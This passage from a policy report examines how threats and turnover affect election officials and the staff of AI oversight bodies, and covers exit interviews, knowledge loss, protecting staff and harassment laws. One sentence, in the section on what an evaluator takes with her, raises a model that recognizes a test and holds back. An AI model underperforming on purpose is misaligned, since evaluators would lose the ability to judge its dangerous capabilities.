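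EVIC's *From Scarcity to Safety* found that safety worries and a lack of resources each made officials more inclined to leave. Officials who felt capable and in control of their work, and who cared strongly about public service, were especially sensitive to safety concerns. If that holds for AI evaluators, intimidation could drive out an oversight body's most committed people first. But the study measured intentions to leave, and many people who think about leaving stay.

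### What happened to public health officials

American public health officials faced similar hostility during the COVID-19 pandemic, and several research groups have studied their departures. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* combined news reports with a survey of local health departments, covering March 2020 to January 2021. In the survey, 57 percent of the departments that replied reported harassment. The researchers also identified 222 departures of health officials nationally, 36 percent of them alongside reports of harassment. Harassment may not have caused all of that 36 percent, because when more than half of departments have experienced it, many of the people who leave will have experienced it too, whatever their reasons for going.

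Interviews reveal more about those reasons, but people tend to give several at once. In *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 12 participants described threats to themselves and their families, county commissioners who did not support them, extreme hours and burnout. Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026), in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, found 28 resignations linked to harassment in 50 newspaper articles. They caution that such counts don't show how common the problem was, and their search terms favoured stories about harassed officials who resigned. One of the 28, a director, said she needed to protect her children, but she had also just received a promising job offer as a nurse.

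*Insights from the front line* summarises other research that associates harassment with a higher risk that health workers leave or intend to. But departures can surge for different reasons. *Study shows increase in government healthcare workers leaving the public health workforce* (McDill, 2026) describes another rise in 2024 and 2025, as a new administration reshaped federal health policy.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of threats on actual resignations among either election or health officials. Judging from the election data, intimidation most likely pushed out some officials who would otherwise have stayed, mostly in large or contested places, and added to a rise in turnover that had older causes. If the trend from before 2020 had continued, four-year turnover would have been about 36 percent in 2024. It was about five points higher, so roughly one in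 eight of the offices that changed hands would not have done so on the old trend. Intimidation accounts for only part of that excess, since the pandemic and other changes after 2020 also contributed. In *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (Parks, 2025), Orey connects the rise with burnout, threats and harassment, but also points to chronic underfunding.

### Why job offers make AI departures hard to read

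Better-paid jobs at AI companies are the main confounder in any study of why oversight staff leave. An evaluator who leads a prominent test of a new model is more likely to attract both hostile attention and recruiters, so hostile attention and departures can appear related even if neither affects the other.

Suppose that 12 of a body's 36 evaluators receive threats in a year and four of them leave, while only two of the other 24 do. Threatened evaluators seem to be leaving at four times the normal rate. Now suppose that eight of the 12 had job offers, compared with four of the 24, and that everyone who left had an offer:

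| | Had an offer | Left | Had no offer | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Not threatened | 4 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In this invented case, half of the evaluators with offers quit, whether or not they had received threats, and nobody without an offer quit. The offers account for the whole difference.

Adjusting for offers can also understate the effect of intimidation. A frightened evaluator may start answering recruiters she used to ignore, and treating the resulting offer as a separate cause hides the intimidation's role. The body therefore needs to know whether she had an offer, and when and why she started looking. If she was threatened in March and began looking in April, the threat may have prompted the search. An unsolicited offer in March, two months before any threat, is more likely to be a separate cause.

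### A procedure for an AI oversight body

An oversight body can calculate a **baseline departure rate** by dividing each year's departures by the average number of staff. It needs several years of figures, because a single year is too noisy. It helps to count retirements, dismissals and expired contracts separately, and to check why contracts expired, since a political superior can punish an evaluator by declining to renew one. Most AI oversight bodies are too young to have a long record, so they may have to use the rate for technical staff elsewhere in their department as a baseline.

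The best comparison group is people with similar skills and pay who don't publish findings about AI companies, such as engineers who build AI tools for the same ministry. Recruiters want these engineers too, but outsiders have less reason to be angry with them. If yearly turnover rises from 10 to 20 percent among evaluators and from 10 to 15 percent among the engineers, it has risen five points more among evaluators. In a unit of 36, that is about two people, so the comparison can support the individual evidence but can't replace it.

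The incident log shows when each incident happened. To date the decision to leave, the exit interviewer should ask when the leaver first thought seriously about going and when she first looked for another job. The resignation date is less useful because it may come months after the decision. The body should also decide in advance how soon after an incident a job search must begin for the two to count as possibly connected, because in an office with an incident every month, every departure will follow one.

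**Exit interviews should record every reason for leaving.** Most leavers have more than one, and a form with a single box for the "main reason" loses the others. The interviewer should let the leaver explain first, then ask about pay, workload, management, family, health and intimidation in turn. The last and most useful question is whether the person would still have left within a year if the intimidation had not happened. EVIC also asks election officials about their eligibility for retirement. Asking all staff about this before they leave makes ordinary retirements easier to recognize later.

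**The record should show where each evaluator went and how her pay changed.** An evaluator who leaves without another job, or for a lower salary, probably did not leave for money. One who doubles her pay at an AI company may have, but her interview and the dates still matter. The record should also show whether she tested her new employer's models, because that raises a separate question about her independence.

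Someone outside the body should then place each departure in one of four categories.

| Category | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Driven out | Intimidation came before the job search, and the leaver says she would otherwise have stayed |
| Partly driven out | Intimidation was one reason, but she might have left anyway |
| Unrelated | The interview and the log show no connection with intimidation |
| Unknown | She declined the interview, or the evidence conflicts |

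Gloria would probably belong in the second category, unless he said he would have stayed without the threats. Dawson would belong in the third.

The body should publish the result as a range. Suppose that, of five people who left, intimidation drove out one and partly drove out two, one left for unrelated reasons, and one refused an interview. The body would then report that intimidation played a part in three or four of the departures but was clearly decisive in only one. That one case justifies an investigation even if the office's turnover is normal for the year.

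## What an agency loses when experienced staff leave

When an experienced official leaves, her successor may be just as able and still not know why the office does things the way it does. Most people who run elections assume this leads to mistakes. That is harder to prove than it sounds, and the best evidence comes from Brazilian schools rather than from elections.

### Ballot errors in Pennsylvania

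In October 2023, Greene County, Pennsylvania, told voters that some of its mail ballots listed two races for district judge when there was only one. It then found school board candidates listed in the wrong order. Days before the election, it found ballots telling people to vote for up to three county commissioners when the limit was two, a mistake that could have invalidated their votes. Four years earlier, the county's top two election officials had more than 24 years of experience between them, but both had since left. The next director resigned after nine months, and his successor started two weeks before the election and left after four weeks in the job.

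Votebeat's *Increase in ballot errors coincides with turnover among county election officials* (2023) counted 16 errors in 12 counties that autumn, twice the previous record of eight in 2021. Walker's *A deficit of experienced voting officials could mean trouble* (2024) reports an analysis by Votebeat and another newsroom, Spotlight PA, which found that four of the five counties with the most ballot and administrative errors since 2019 were among those with the highest turnover. By then, 58 officials who had helped to run the November 2019 election had left, and Pennsylvania's top county officials had 293 fewer years of experience between them, a drop of 21 percent.

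This is a correlation, and five counties are too few to make it a strong one. The newsrooms did not say how many counties they counted as having high turnover. If it was a third of the state's 67, four or more of five counties picked at random would be in that group about 4 percent of the time, and if it was half, about 19 percent of the time.

The count of errors also depends on press coverage. Genya Coulter of the Open Source Election Technology Institute began collecting reports of misprinted ballots in 2022, after noticing more news stories about them. The newsrooms added errors from other news reports. The press might have missed mistakes in 2019 that it would have reported in 2023.

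Other factors could also explain the errors. Pennsylvania opened mail voting to everyone in 2020, and Coulter says errors usually rise where it is new. Municipal ballots are also the longest and most complicated. But errors doubled between 2021 and 2023, both municipal years after the change, so neither factor explains the increase. Turnover doesn't clearly explain it either. Half of the 58 officials left in 2020, and successors who stayed would have known the job better in 2023 than in 2021. Errors can also cause turnover, since a director whose ballots go wrong may resign or lose the job.

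Luzerne County is the clearest example. Its election director resigned in 2019 amid ethics questions, and its long-time deputy left just before the 2020 election. About half a dozen directors and deputies followed, many with little or no election experience, according to Spotlight PA (2025). In November 2022, about a third of the county's precincts ran out of ballot paper. The district attorney investigated and concluded that turnover and inexperience were the main causes. Walker told Radio Chatskill that "nobody really knew what the right steps were to take". He added that the county has since stabilized under a director with several years of experience, though minor errors persist.

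Even in Luzerne, low pay may have caused both the turnover and the errors. Spotlight PA (2023) reported that the county's last four directors had earned $64,500, the lowest salary among similarly sized counties in a national survey. A county that pays badly will struggle to hire good people and to keep them.

### How much experience has gone nationally

The share of chief local election officials with six or more years in post fell from 60 percent in 2006 to 47 percent in 2024, States Newsroom reports. Still, 60 percent of the officials in charge in 2024 had already run a presidential election in their jurisdiction. Ferrer and colleagues put that share at above 70 percent in the 2000s and 66 percent in 2020, so the decline has been gradual.

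Newcomers also know more than their years in the post suggest. Ferrer and colleagues found that chiefs in EVIC's 2023 survey who had taken over since 2022 had already worked in elections for more than eight years on average. In jurisdictions with more than 100,000 voting-age residents, where turnover had risen most sharply, the average was 11 years. Many had been deputies or had worked elsewhere in the field.

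Issue One's figures look much worse. *The High Cost of High Turnover* (Beckel, Minkin and colleagues, 2023) found that the officials who had left in 11 western states took more than 1,800 years of experience with them. In the 161 counties with a new chief, typical experience dropped from about eight years to about one. That drop is hard to reconcile with the national survey unless the western figure mostly counts time in the top job. If it does, the figure was bound to be very low, because nobody who took over after November 2020 could have had three years in the post when Issue One published in September 2023.

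Nationally, then, election offices have lost some local knowledge but kept much of their general skill. An AI oversight body has less reason to expect to keep that skill when staff leave. A county can promote a deputy or hire from thousands of other election offices, but only a few organizations in the world have tested the most advanced models before release, and several of those are the companies that built them.

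### What happened to Brazilian schools

Elections in Brazil have caused staff turnover that is close to random, unlike turnover in American counties. Municipalities run about two-thirds of the country's primary schools, and local politicians choose about 60 percent of the headmasters. When a new party wins the mayor's office, many school staff change.

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the governing party had barely lost with those where it had barely won. This regression discontinuity design relies on luck largely deciding near ties, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a 2018 version of the paper, which covers the 2008 and 2012 elections, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points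 within a year, and the share of teachers who were new to their school by 11 points.

Test scores a year after the election were 0.08 standard deviations lower for fourth graders and 0.05 lower for eighth graders. Drops of this size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. The effect is small for any one child, but about a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education programmes.

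Akhtari and colleagues then looked at schools that the mayor does not control in the same places. If the change of party had hurt pupils through the local economy or crime, scores should have fallen there as well. Neither scores nor staff replacement changed significantly in those schools. The difference between the two kinds of school was statistically significant for fourth graders but not for eighth graders.

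Less qualified staff seem to explain only part of the fall in scores. The new headmasters had 1.8 fewer years of experience, and the share of teachers with a degree was 7.3 percentage points lower. Judging from how experience and degrees relate to scores elsewhere in the data, these differences account for a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations, between a quarter and two-fifths of the total. Headmasters in the affected schools also reported fewer teacher meetings, less training, a less coordinated curriculum and late textbooks. This disruption probably caused much of the damage. If so, an AI body that replaces an evaluator with somebody equally qualified may still do worse work for a while.

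Staff replacement was not the only change in the study, because a new mayor also controls the officials who manage the schools and how they spend their money, although total spending did not fall. The result also may not hold everywhere. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian findings but found no effect on test scores when applying the same method to Chile. Disruption can also begin before a new government arrives. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that politicians who have lost an election reshuffle staff before they leave office.

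Moynihan, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, describes research on the US Post Office, whose performance improved after it adopted a civil service system because fewer staff left, especially in election years. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied more recent federal personnel records, from 1997 to 2019, and found substantial turnover among political appointees but virtually no political cycle in turnover among civil servants.

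### Staff who stay but stop learning

An agency can also lose expertise while its staff stay. Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, studied American agencies in which political appointees had concentrated influence over policy in their own hands. He found that this reduced expertise because more people left and those who remained put less effort into learning. In an article for *The Journal of Politics*, based on his survey of federal executives, he found that civil servants who saw their agency as politicized were more likely to leave it and less likely to do the things that build policy expertise.

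The survey relied on respondents' own judgement of what was "politicized", and Richardson found that people who disagreed with their political appointees were more likely to report politicization. Some of them may have lost interest in the job because they disliked the policy, and would have done so even under appointees who left them alone. The survey is good evidence that perceived politicization, departures and reduced learning occur together, but weaker evidence that perceived politicization causes the other two.

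*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* examines Israeli civil servants during the government's attempt to curb the Supreme Court and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Those who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or put effort into their work. Such withdrawal would be hard to spot in an AI oversight body, where turnover could look normal while evaluators ran the same tests as last year and stopped objecting to edits.

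### Why secure jobs encourage people to learn

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers an explanation for why officials under political pressure might stop building expertise. Its model has a legislature and an official, who chooses a policy in each of two periods. Events also affect the result, and an official who has put in the effort to become an expert knows what those events will be and can correct for them. Some officials, the "zealots", care about the result, though they want a somewhat different one from the legislature. The "slackers" care only about pay, and by the second period they can always earn more outside government.

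1. Slackers never become experts, because learning costs them effort and brings them nothing. They leave after the first period.
2. The legislature gives no freedom to an official who knows no more than it does. It gives an expert more room, because she can correct for events, and accepts that she will also tilt the result towards her own preference.
3. Zealots value that freedom, so it works as a kind of pay that only they want. It can keep them in a job with a lower salary.
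4. Zealots become experts only if they expect to stay long enough to use what they learn.

The last step comes down to a simple condition. Let *c* be the cost of learning and *a* the benefit to the official of being an expert now. Let *b* be how much better she expects the later results to be if she stays than if a successor takes over, *w* the extra salary she gives up by staying, and *p* the chance that she can keep her job if she wants it. She learns if:

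*a* + *p*(*b* − *w*) ≥ *c*

Gailmard and Patty assume that *a* is smaller than *c*, so nobody becomes an expert for the sake of one period. The decision therefore depends on *p*, the chance of staying. With invented values of *c* = 10, *a* = 6, *b* = 8 and *w* = 3, the official will learn only if 6 + 5*p* is at least 10, which means she needs at least an 80 percent chance of keeping her job. If the salary gap *w* grows to 5, she would need a chance of 133 percent, so even complete job security could not make up for the higher outside salary.

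Security is not enough, because *b* depends on the legislature giving the official room to use her knowledge. Another drawback is that this model has no neutral experts, so the legislature must choose between experts with views of their own and no experts at all. When policy outcomes are easy to predict, or officials want something very different from what the legislature wants, the legislature may do better with untrained staff who follow instructions.

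Several of the assumptions fit AI evaluators badly, especially the assumption that learning does not raise what an official could earn elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty show that their results hold even if only part of the expertise is specific to the job, provided the outside reward is not so large that slackers learn too. In AI, the reward may well be that large. Evaluators would then learn with or without a secure job, and security would matter mainly for keeping them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled both situations and concluded that agencies whose expertise is well paid in the private sector need quite different personnel policies.

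Some of an evaluator's knowledge may be useful only in her office, and some may be valuable to other employers. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) gives examples of both kinds from federal agencies. Knowing how to use an antiquated agency database is worth nothing elsewhere, whereas private employers will pay for somebody who can write regulations. They will also pay for an evaluator who can design a good test of hacking skills.

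The model also leaves out obsolescence. If half of what an evaluator learns this year is useless next year, *b* shrinks. In the example with a salary gap of 3, a fall in *b* from 8 to 7 would mean she learns only if she is certain to keep her job.

Most evaluators don't set policy, but they do choose which tests to run and what to publish. If a minister takes control of publication, an evaluator who cares about the results has less reason to build up expertise, even if her job is safe. The model is probably most useful for AI oversight here, because it explains how an agency could decline without dismissing anyone.

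### How threats affect who takes the job

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models threats against officials, which Gailmard and Patty leave out. The title means "silver or lead", a bribe or a bullet. In the model, groups that want to influence policy can offer bribes, threaten punishment or do both. Punishment makes public office less rewarding, which discourages able people from seeking it.

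Suppose an evaluator values her job at 100 and, on the same scale, values avoiding the guilt and legal risk of softening a finding at 20.

- **With bribes alone**, a company has to offer at least 20. She can refuse and keep her 100, so the offer cannot leave her worse off.
- **With a threat worth 15 as well**, refusing leaves her with 85. The company now needs to offer only 5, because accepting also gives her 100 + 5 − 20 = 85.

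Threats make an official cheaper to bribe, and they make her job worse whether or not she gives in. Some people who would have applied for it will now prefer the work they could get elsewhere. If the ablest candidates have the best alternatives, they will be the first to stay away.

*¿Plata o Plomo?*, by Dal Bó and colleagues, predicts more corruption and less able officials when threats are easier to make. It also predicts that cheaper bribes can lower the quality of officials once threats are possible, possibly because more groups try bribery and each brings threats along with its offer. Immunity from accusations should reduce corruption where courts are weak and may attract better people, since a false accusation is itself a punishment.

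The model's treatment of bribes is the part that applies least clearly to AI evaluators. The usual inducement is a job at an AI company, which is legal and which many evaluators would want anyway. The prospect of such a job can draw able people into government posts and still weaken their findings, so good applicants don't prove that a body is independent. Ability and outside pay are also less closely linked than the example suggests, because some excellent evaluators will accept less money for work they believe in. That is only partly reassuring, since EVIC found that the election officials most committed to public service were especially sensitive to worries about safety.

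Turnover figures and exit interviews cover only people who were hired, so they miss anyone whom intimidation deters from applying. To detect that loss, an oversight body would have to track its applications. If the number of qualified applicants falls after a public attack on its staff, while the same ministry's other technical posts attract as many as before, intimidation is a likely reason.

### What an evaluator takes with her

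Civic Roundtable (2026), a vendor with an interest in the problem, says election offices lose two kinds of knowledge when experienced staff leave. Procedural knowledge is how to carry out a task, and it is often kept in someone's inbox or a badly organized shared folder. Contextual knowledge is the judgement behind the procedure, such as why a rule works as it does in a particular county, and offices seldom record it.

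Written guidance helps less than its writers expect when the reader lacks context. Devin Rhoads, who took over elections in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, in 2023, told Walker that the state's instructions contained abbreviations he didn't know. He wished the instructions were "more like a cookbook".

Nobody appears to have measured what AI testing bodies lose when staff leave. The following table applies the same distinction to their work, with rough estimates of how long each kind of knowledge lasts.

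| Knowledge | Where it usually is | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, code and past scores | Files | Months to a year or two, until models outgrow the test |
| Legal powers and procedures | Files | Years |
| Tricks for getting the best performance from a current model | Partly in code, mostly in people's heads | Months |
| Judging whether a surprising score is real | People's heads | Years |
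| Why the team set a threshold or dropped a test | Emails and people's heads | As long as anyone may dispute the decision |
| Whom to call at each company, and what it has informally agreed to | People's heads | Until the contact moves on |

When an employee leaves, the agency loses what they knew until a successor learns it or it goes out of date, whichever comes first. If a trick for testing one company's models takes three months to rediscover, but the next model makes it useless in two, the agency loses two months' use of it. If judging surprising scores takes two years to learn and the skill stays useful for ten, the agency loses two years' use of it. Fast progress therefore makes some departures less damaging than they would be in elections, where a Greene County party chairman guessed that a new director needs three or four years to get up to speed.

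The most serious loss is an evaluator's judgement. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model cannot do it, that somebody set up the test badly, or that the model recognized the test and held back. An experienced evaluator has seen all three before, but a newcomer with the same files may simply report that the model cannot do the task.

Personal contacts matter most to bodies without legal powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose access may depend partly on personal trust. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, keeps its right to demand documents when an evaluator leaves.

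Mistakes in AI testing will also be harder to notice than Pennsylvania's ballot errors. Thousands of voters see a misprinted ballot, and somebody complains, but a test that misses a dangerous ability produces a reassuring report, and nobody may notice until someone misuses the model. To find out how much of its knowledge exists only in people's heads, an agency could ask a newcomer to repeat an old evaluation using only the files. Anything the newcomer has to ask a colleague is something nobody has written down.

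### When turnover helps

Some departures improve an office. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the people who leave after the first period never learned the job, and the legislature loses nothing when they go. Gailmard and Patty also acknowledge that secure tenure removes one way of motivating staff. A body that can never dismiss anyone will keep its weak evaluators and any who have grown too friendly with the companies they test. Luzerne's director left amid ethics questions, and keeping her might also have done damage.

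Turnover can also spread knowledge. When Pennsylvania needed someone to train its new election directors, it hired Dori Sawyer, Montgomery County's election director, who had about two and a half years' experience. The county's loss gave directors across the state a teacher who had done the job. An evaluator who moves from London to Brussels could likewise spread knowledge between AI oversight bodies, which have few skilled people to draw on and tend to work out their methods alone.

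New staff are most valuable where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Somebody who left an AI company last month may know more about how its newest models behave than an evaluator who has spent five years in government. She also brings loyalties to that company, and perhaps shares in it, so the gain depends on which models the agency asks her to test. The pace of replacement matters as much as who arrives. Two newcomers a year in a team of 36 can learn from colleagues who know why the tests were designed as they were. If half the team leaves at once, as can happen when a new political superior takes over, there may be nobody left who can explain the tests.

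## Protecting staff from threats by the public

Hostile strangers can reach oversight staff at home, at the office, or by phone and email. An employer can guard against all three without waiting for the police or the courts. Prosecutions and lawsuits take years and depend on people outside the organization.

### Keeping home addresses private

American property records and court files often contain home addresses, and companies called data brokers copy the addresses and sell them online. An official can ask the state to leave her address out of the records it publishes. In some states she can also join an address confidentiality programme, which hides the addresses of people in danger, such as victims of domestic violence.

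Election officials used to get little help keeping their personal information private. In testimony on an Oregon bill, the Brennan Center said that officials had no time to call data brokers repeatedly or to find out whether they qualified for the state's privacy programme. Oregon passed the bill in 2022 and extended its existing privacy protections to election workers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Election Worker Safety and Privacy* (2024) notes.

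Timing is the main weakness of these laws. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of state laws on election officials, describes an Arizona law that lets officials remove personal details from public records if they believe their life or safety is in danger. By then, data brokers may already have copies. An AI oversight body should remove its staff's addresses before it publishes a contested evaluation, and check again every few months because brokers often restore deleted entries. Commercial services do this for a yearly fee, usually at most a few hundred dollars per person.

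Removing a home address does not help against people who already know it, and most face-to-face threats happen away from home. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, a group of election and police leaders, breaks down the Brennan Center's 2026 survey in *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026). Among officials threatened in person, 74 percent had been threatened at an election office, 35 percent at a polling site and 6 percent at home. Fewer than 80 respondents had received threats in person, so the 6 percent is about five people. But a threat at home also frightens the official's family, and no guard or colleague is there to help.

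Keeping the home addresses of elected officials and candidates secret makes it harder for voters to check that they live in the district. Virginia's 2026 law restricts publication of officials' personal details but allows other ways to verify residency. AI evaluators don't represent a district, so the public loses almost nothing if their addresses are secret. The public would lose more if their shareholdings were secret, because those may reveal a conflict of interest.

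Address confidentiality is rated as adopted, but nobody appears to have compared threats or resignations between officials who used it and those who did not.

### Securing the office

Durham County's ballistic doors and mailroom exhaust system are among the more expensive office security measures. A cheaper first step is an assessment, in which a specialist looks for weak points such as an unlocked side entrance. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026).

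The Trump administration froze this work in 2025, and ProPublica reports that CISA eventually fired or transferred all its election specialists. The Department of Homeland Security replied that CISA had drifted from its legal mission and had been "electioneering". In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the federal cuts, and more than one in five had had a budget request denied. Norden reports that only 6 percent said the state and local response had fully made up for the loss. These figures show how quickly a protection can disappear when another level of government pays for it. They don't show that three-quarters of offices are unsafe, because they cover cybersecurity as well as buildings, and some offices may not have needed to replace what they lost.

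Planning with the police mainly requires time. CSSE recommends that election officials and police meet, share information, agree on roles, write a plan and practise it. It calls this a "proven framework" because the 2024 election went smoothly despite hundreds of bomb threats. The threats were a real challenge, so the planning can be rated as having held. But CSSE does not compare places that had practised a plan with those that had not, and the bomb threats were hoaxes, so an unprepared office might have done as well.

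One in five officials told the Brennan Center that they were "not at all prepared" for swatting, a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home or office. An AI oversight body can give the local police a confidential list of staff addresses and a number to call before officers force a door. The list is itself a risk, so it should go to only one named dispatcher.

Tennessee's limit on campaign spending for home security gives a rough guide to the cost of protecting homes. Since May 2026, the state has let candidates and officeholders spend up to $12,000 of campaign money a year on it. At that rate, protecting all 36 members of the EU's evaluation unit would cost $432,000 a year, though only a few would need it at any one time. Evaluators have no campaign funds, so their employer would have to pay.

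### Reporting and sorting threats

Staff stop reporting threats when they hear nothing back. Amy Cohen, who heads the National Association of State Election Directors, said that election officials never really know whether anyone is investigating the threats they report (Romero and Charalambous, 2024, *DOJ task force, formed in 2021 to fight election threats*). Many had come to see reporting as "pointless". The Colorado secretary of state's office had referred 1,140 threats to the Justice Department since January 2023, of which 13 led to investigations and one to a prosecution.

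An oversight body can make sure its staff get an answer, even if it cannot make prosecutors act. The following procedure would suit a small office and take up part of one person's job.

1. The recipient forwards the message unaltered to one named colleague and does not reply.
2. The colleague checks whether the message threatens harm, names a time, place or method, or shows knowledge of the recipient's home, family or routine. She also searches the incident log for earlier messages from the same sender.
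3. If the message threatens harm, she calls the police that day. If it also contains any of the other details, the employer offers the recipient security at home or somewhere else to stay.
4. She logs everything else and reviews it weekly, because someone who moves from insults to questions about an evaluator's children is a growing concern even if no single message is a crime.
5. Within two working days, she tells the recipient what she did and why.

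A colleague can also screen the inbox of an evaluator who has just published a contested finding. This spares her from reading the abuse, but she should still hear about any threat that affects her safety.

Systems for reporting threats are rated "adopted". Maine's 2022 law on election officials includes reporting requirements for threats, but there seems to be no published evidence that these requirements made officials safer or more likely to stay. An obvious risk is that such a system collects hundreds of reports and nobody reads them.

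### State laws against threatening election officials

Public Citizen lists 23 states that have passed laws to protect election officials since January 2022. The Movement Advancement Project's *Laws Protecting Election Officials Against Threats* (2026) counts 19 states and the District of Columbia, leaving out Alabama, Arizona, Hawaii and North Dakota. Alabama increased penalties for crimes against election officials, North Dakota banned intimidating them, and Arizona passed a privacy law, so these three states seem to belong in the count. Hawaii's law, on openly carrying weapons near polling places, is more doubtful. A count of 22 or 23 is probably better than 19. Ten more states have older laws that specifically mention election officials, which brings the total to about 33.

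The Utah State Legislature's *Protection of Election Workers* (2023) sorts the bills into several kinds. Many create new crimes of harassment or intimidation, some misdemeanors and some felonies. Other bills increase existing penalties, protect personal information or set up groups to study the threats.

Two laws from 2024 show how much they can differ:

- **Wisconsin's SB 822** covers election workers. Physically assaulting one is a felony punishable by up to 18 months in prison. Publicizing a worker's phone number, address or other identifying information, while knowing that this could lead to threats or harm, is a misdemeanor.
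- **Washington's HB 1241** covers election officials. It makes harassing one a class C felony, which carries up to five years in prison in that state. Harassment includes threats of bodily injury, property damage or confinement. Officials who experience it can apply to the state's address confidentiality programme.

Many laws protect workers only at certain times. The Campaign Legal Center's *States Should Protect Everyday Americans Who Safeguard Our Democracy* points out that older laws often protect election workers only on election day. Threats can begin weeks earlier and continue through recounts. New Hampshire's 2022 law covers election workers while they are performing their duties, and a 2024 bill there would have added retaliation for work already done. The same gap would be serious for AI evaluators, who are likely to receive most threats after their report is published.

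### Do harassment laws punish protected speech?

A ban on "harassing" officials may also punish people for criticizing them. The First Amendment protects much offensive speech, but not a "true threat", which is a statement that people would reasonably take as a serious expression of intent to commit violence. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must also show that the speaker had some awareness that others would see the statement as threatening.

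Ambiguous statements are hard to prosecute under this standard. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told Romero and Charalambous that "We're going to take you out" could mean killing an official or voting him out. A jury acquitted a Nevada man who had called the secretary of state's office several times and allegedly said that everyone there was "going to ... die".

The objection is strongest against bans on publishing personal information. Suppose an activist posts an evaluator's name and office number and urges people to complain about a flawed test. If he knows that earlier campaigns led to threats, the Wisconsin rule, as Public Citizen summarizes it, might make his post a crime, even though he is criticizing how a public body does its job. An agency could abuse such a law to punish its critics.

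Michigan's narrower law bans intimidating an election official with the specific intent of interfering with the official's election duties. A good law needs a narrow definition of intimidation as well as an intent requirement, because people who complain to an agency also want to influence its work. A law for AI oversight could ban true threats and prohibit publishing home addresses or private phone numbers in order to threaten someone, while still allowing people to publish names and office contact details.

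A law that narrow would leave employers to handle most abuse, since only about 5 percent of the hostile messages in the University of Arkansas collection counted as threats.

### What federal prosecutors achieved

The Justice Department launched its Election Threats Task Force in June 2021 to review reports from election workers and work with the FBI and local federal prosecutors on the serious ones. Romero and Charalambous report that by September 2024, election workers had referred more than 2,000 threats, and the department had opened 100 investigations, charged 20 people and secured 15 convictions.

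Only about one report in 20 led to an investigation, and one in 100 to a charge. The law accounts for some of this. A senior department official said in 2022 that the "vast majority" of the messages were protected speech. About one in five investigations led to a charge. Someone who sends a clear death threat is therefore more likely to be charged than the overall figures suggest, though the risk is still small if the recipient never reports it.

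The U.S. Department of Justice's *Election Threats* page listed 20 cases as of October 2024. At least six of them concerned candidates, political parties or elected politicians rather than people who ran elections. Courts had sentenced 12 defendants, ten of them to prison terms of between 30 days and three and a half years.

The cases were slow. Days after the 2020 election, a caller told Tina Barton, then the clerk of Rochester Hills, Michigan, "we'll f—ing kill you". In July 2024, more than three and a half years later, a court sentenced him to 14 months. CyberScoop's *Picketed at work, confronted at church* reports that by then Barton had cut back on travel and was arriving at church just before the service to avoid confrontations. The conviction may have stopped the caller, but it came too late to help Barton through the worst period.

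In March 2025, a group of senators asked the Justice Department about the status and future of its Election Threats Task Force, according to Route Fifty's *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks* (2025). The department has since archived the task force's web page. *The Justice Department Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps* (Pagliery, 2026) reports that the Public Integrity Section, which led the task force, has lost most of its lawyers to dismissals. The department also deleted its 281-page guide to prosecuting election crimes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the department ended mandatory election-law training for prosecutors and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings. It is unclear whether anyone formally closed the task force, but little of what made it work remains.

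Federal threat law remains in force, but the task force lost its leadership and staff after a change of administration. Oversight staff who rely on national prosecutors depend on a government that may dislike their findings. Local police and state prosecutors can act independently of that government, so an oversight body in the United States should establish contact with both before a threat arises.

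### Did the laws reduce threats or keep people in their jobs?

No published study appears to have compared threats or staff retention before and after one of these state laws took effect, or between states with and without one, so the laws are untested. Most of the convictions on the Justice Department's list were under older federal laws, so they don't show that the new state laws work either.

Comparing threats in states with and without new laws would be misleading, because states had more reason to pass a law if their officials were receiving threats. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that, in early task force figures, 58 percent of potentially criminal threats were in states with lawsuits, recounts or audits after the 2020 election. Colorado, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin were among those states, and all four later passed laws. Even if the laws helped, these states could have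 more threats than states without such disputes. The states without a new law are also a poor control group, because they include Georgia and Pennsylvania, where older laws already covered election officials.

A better study is possible because states passed their laws in different years. Of the 19 states in the narrower count, seven passed their laws in 2022, six in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. Researchers could check whether turnover slowed in each state after its law passed, compared with states that had not yet acted. Ferrer used a similar method to study workload, and the turnover records already exist. Survey data on threats would be much harder to use, because the Brennan Center's 834 replies average only about 17 per state, and answers to its question about whether officials have "ever" experienced mistreatment are slow to reflect change.

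Even a well-designed study might find little effect, because someone who does not expect to be caught has no reason to care whether the penalty is one year or five. A law could still help by persuading local police to take reports seriously, or by reassuring officials that somebody is on their side. Those effects would show up in resignations rather than in the number of threats.

### Suing people who spread lies

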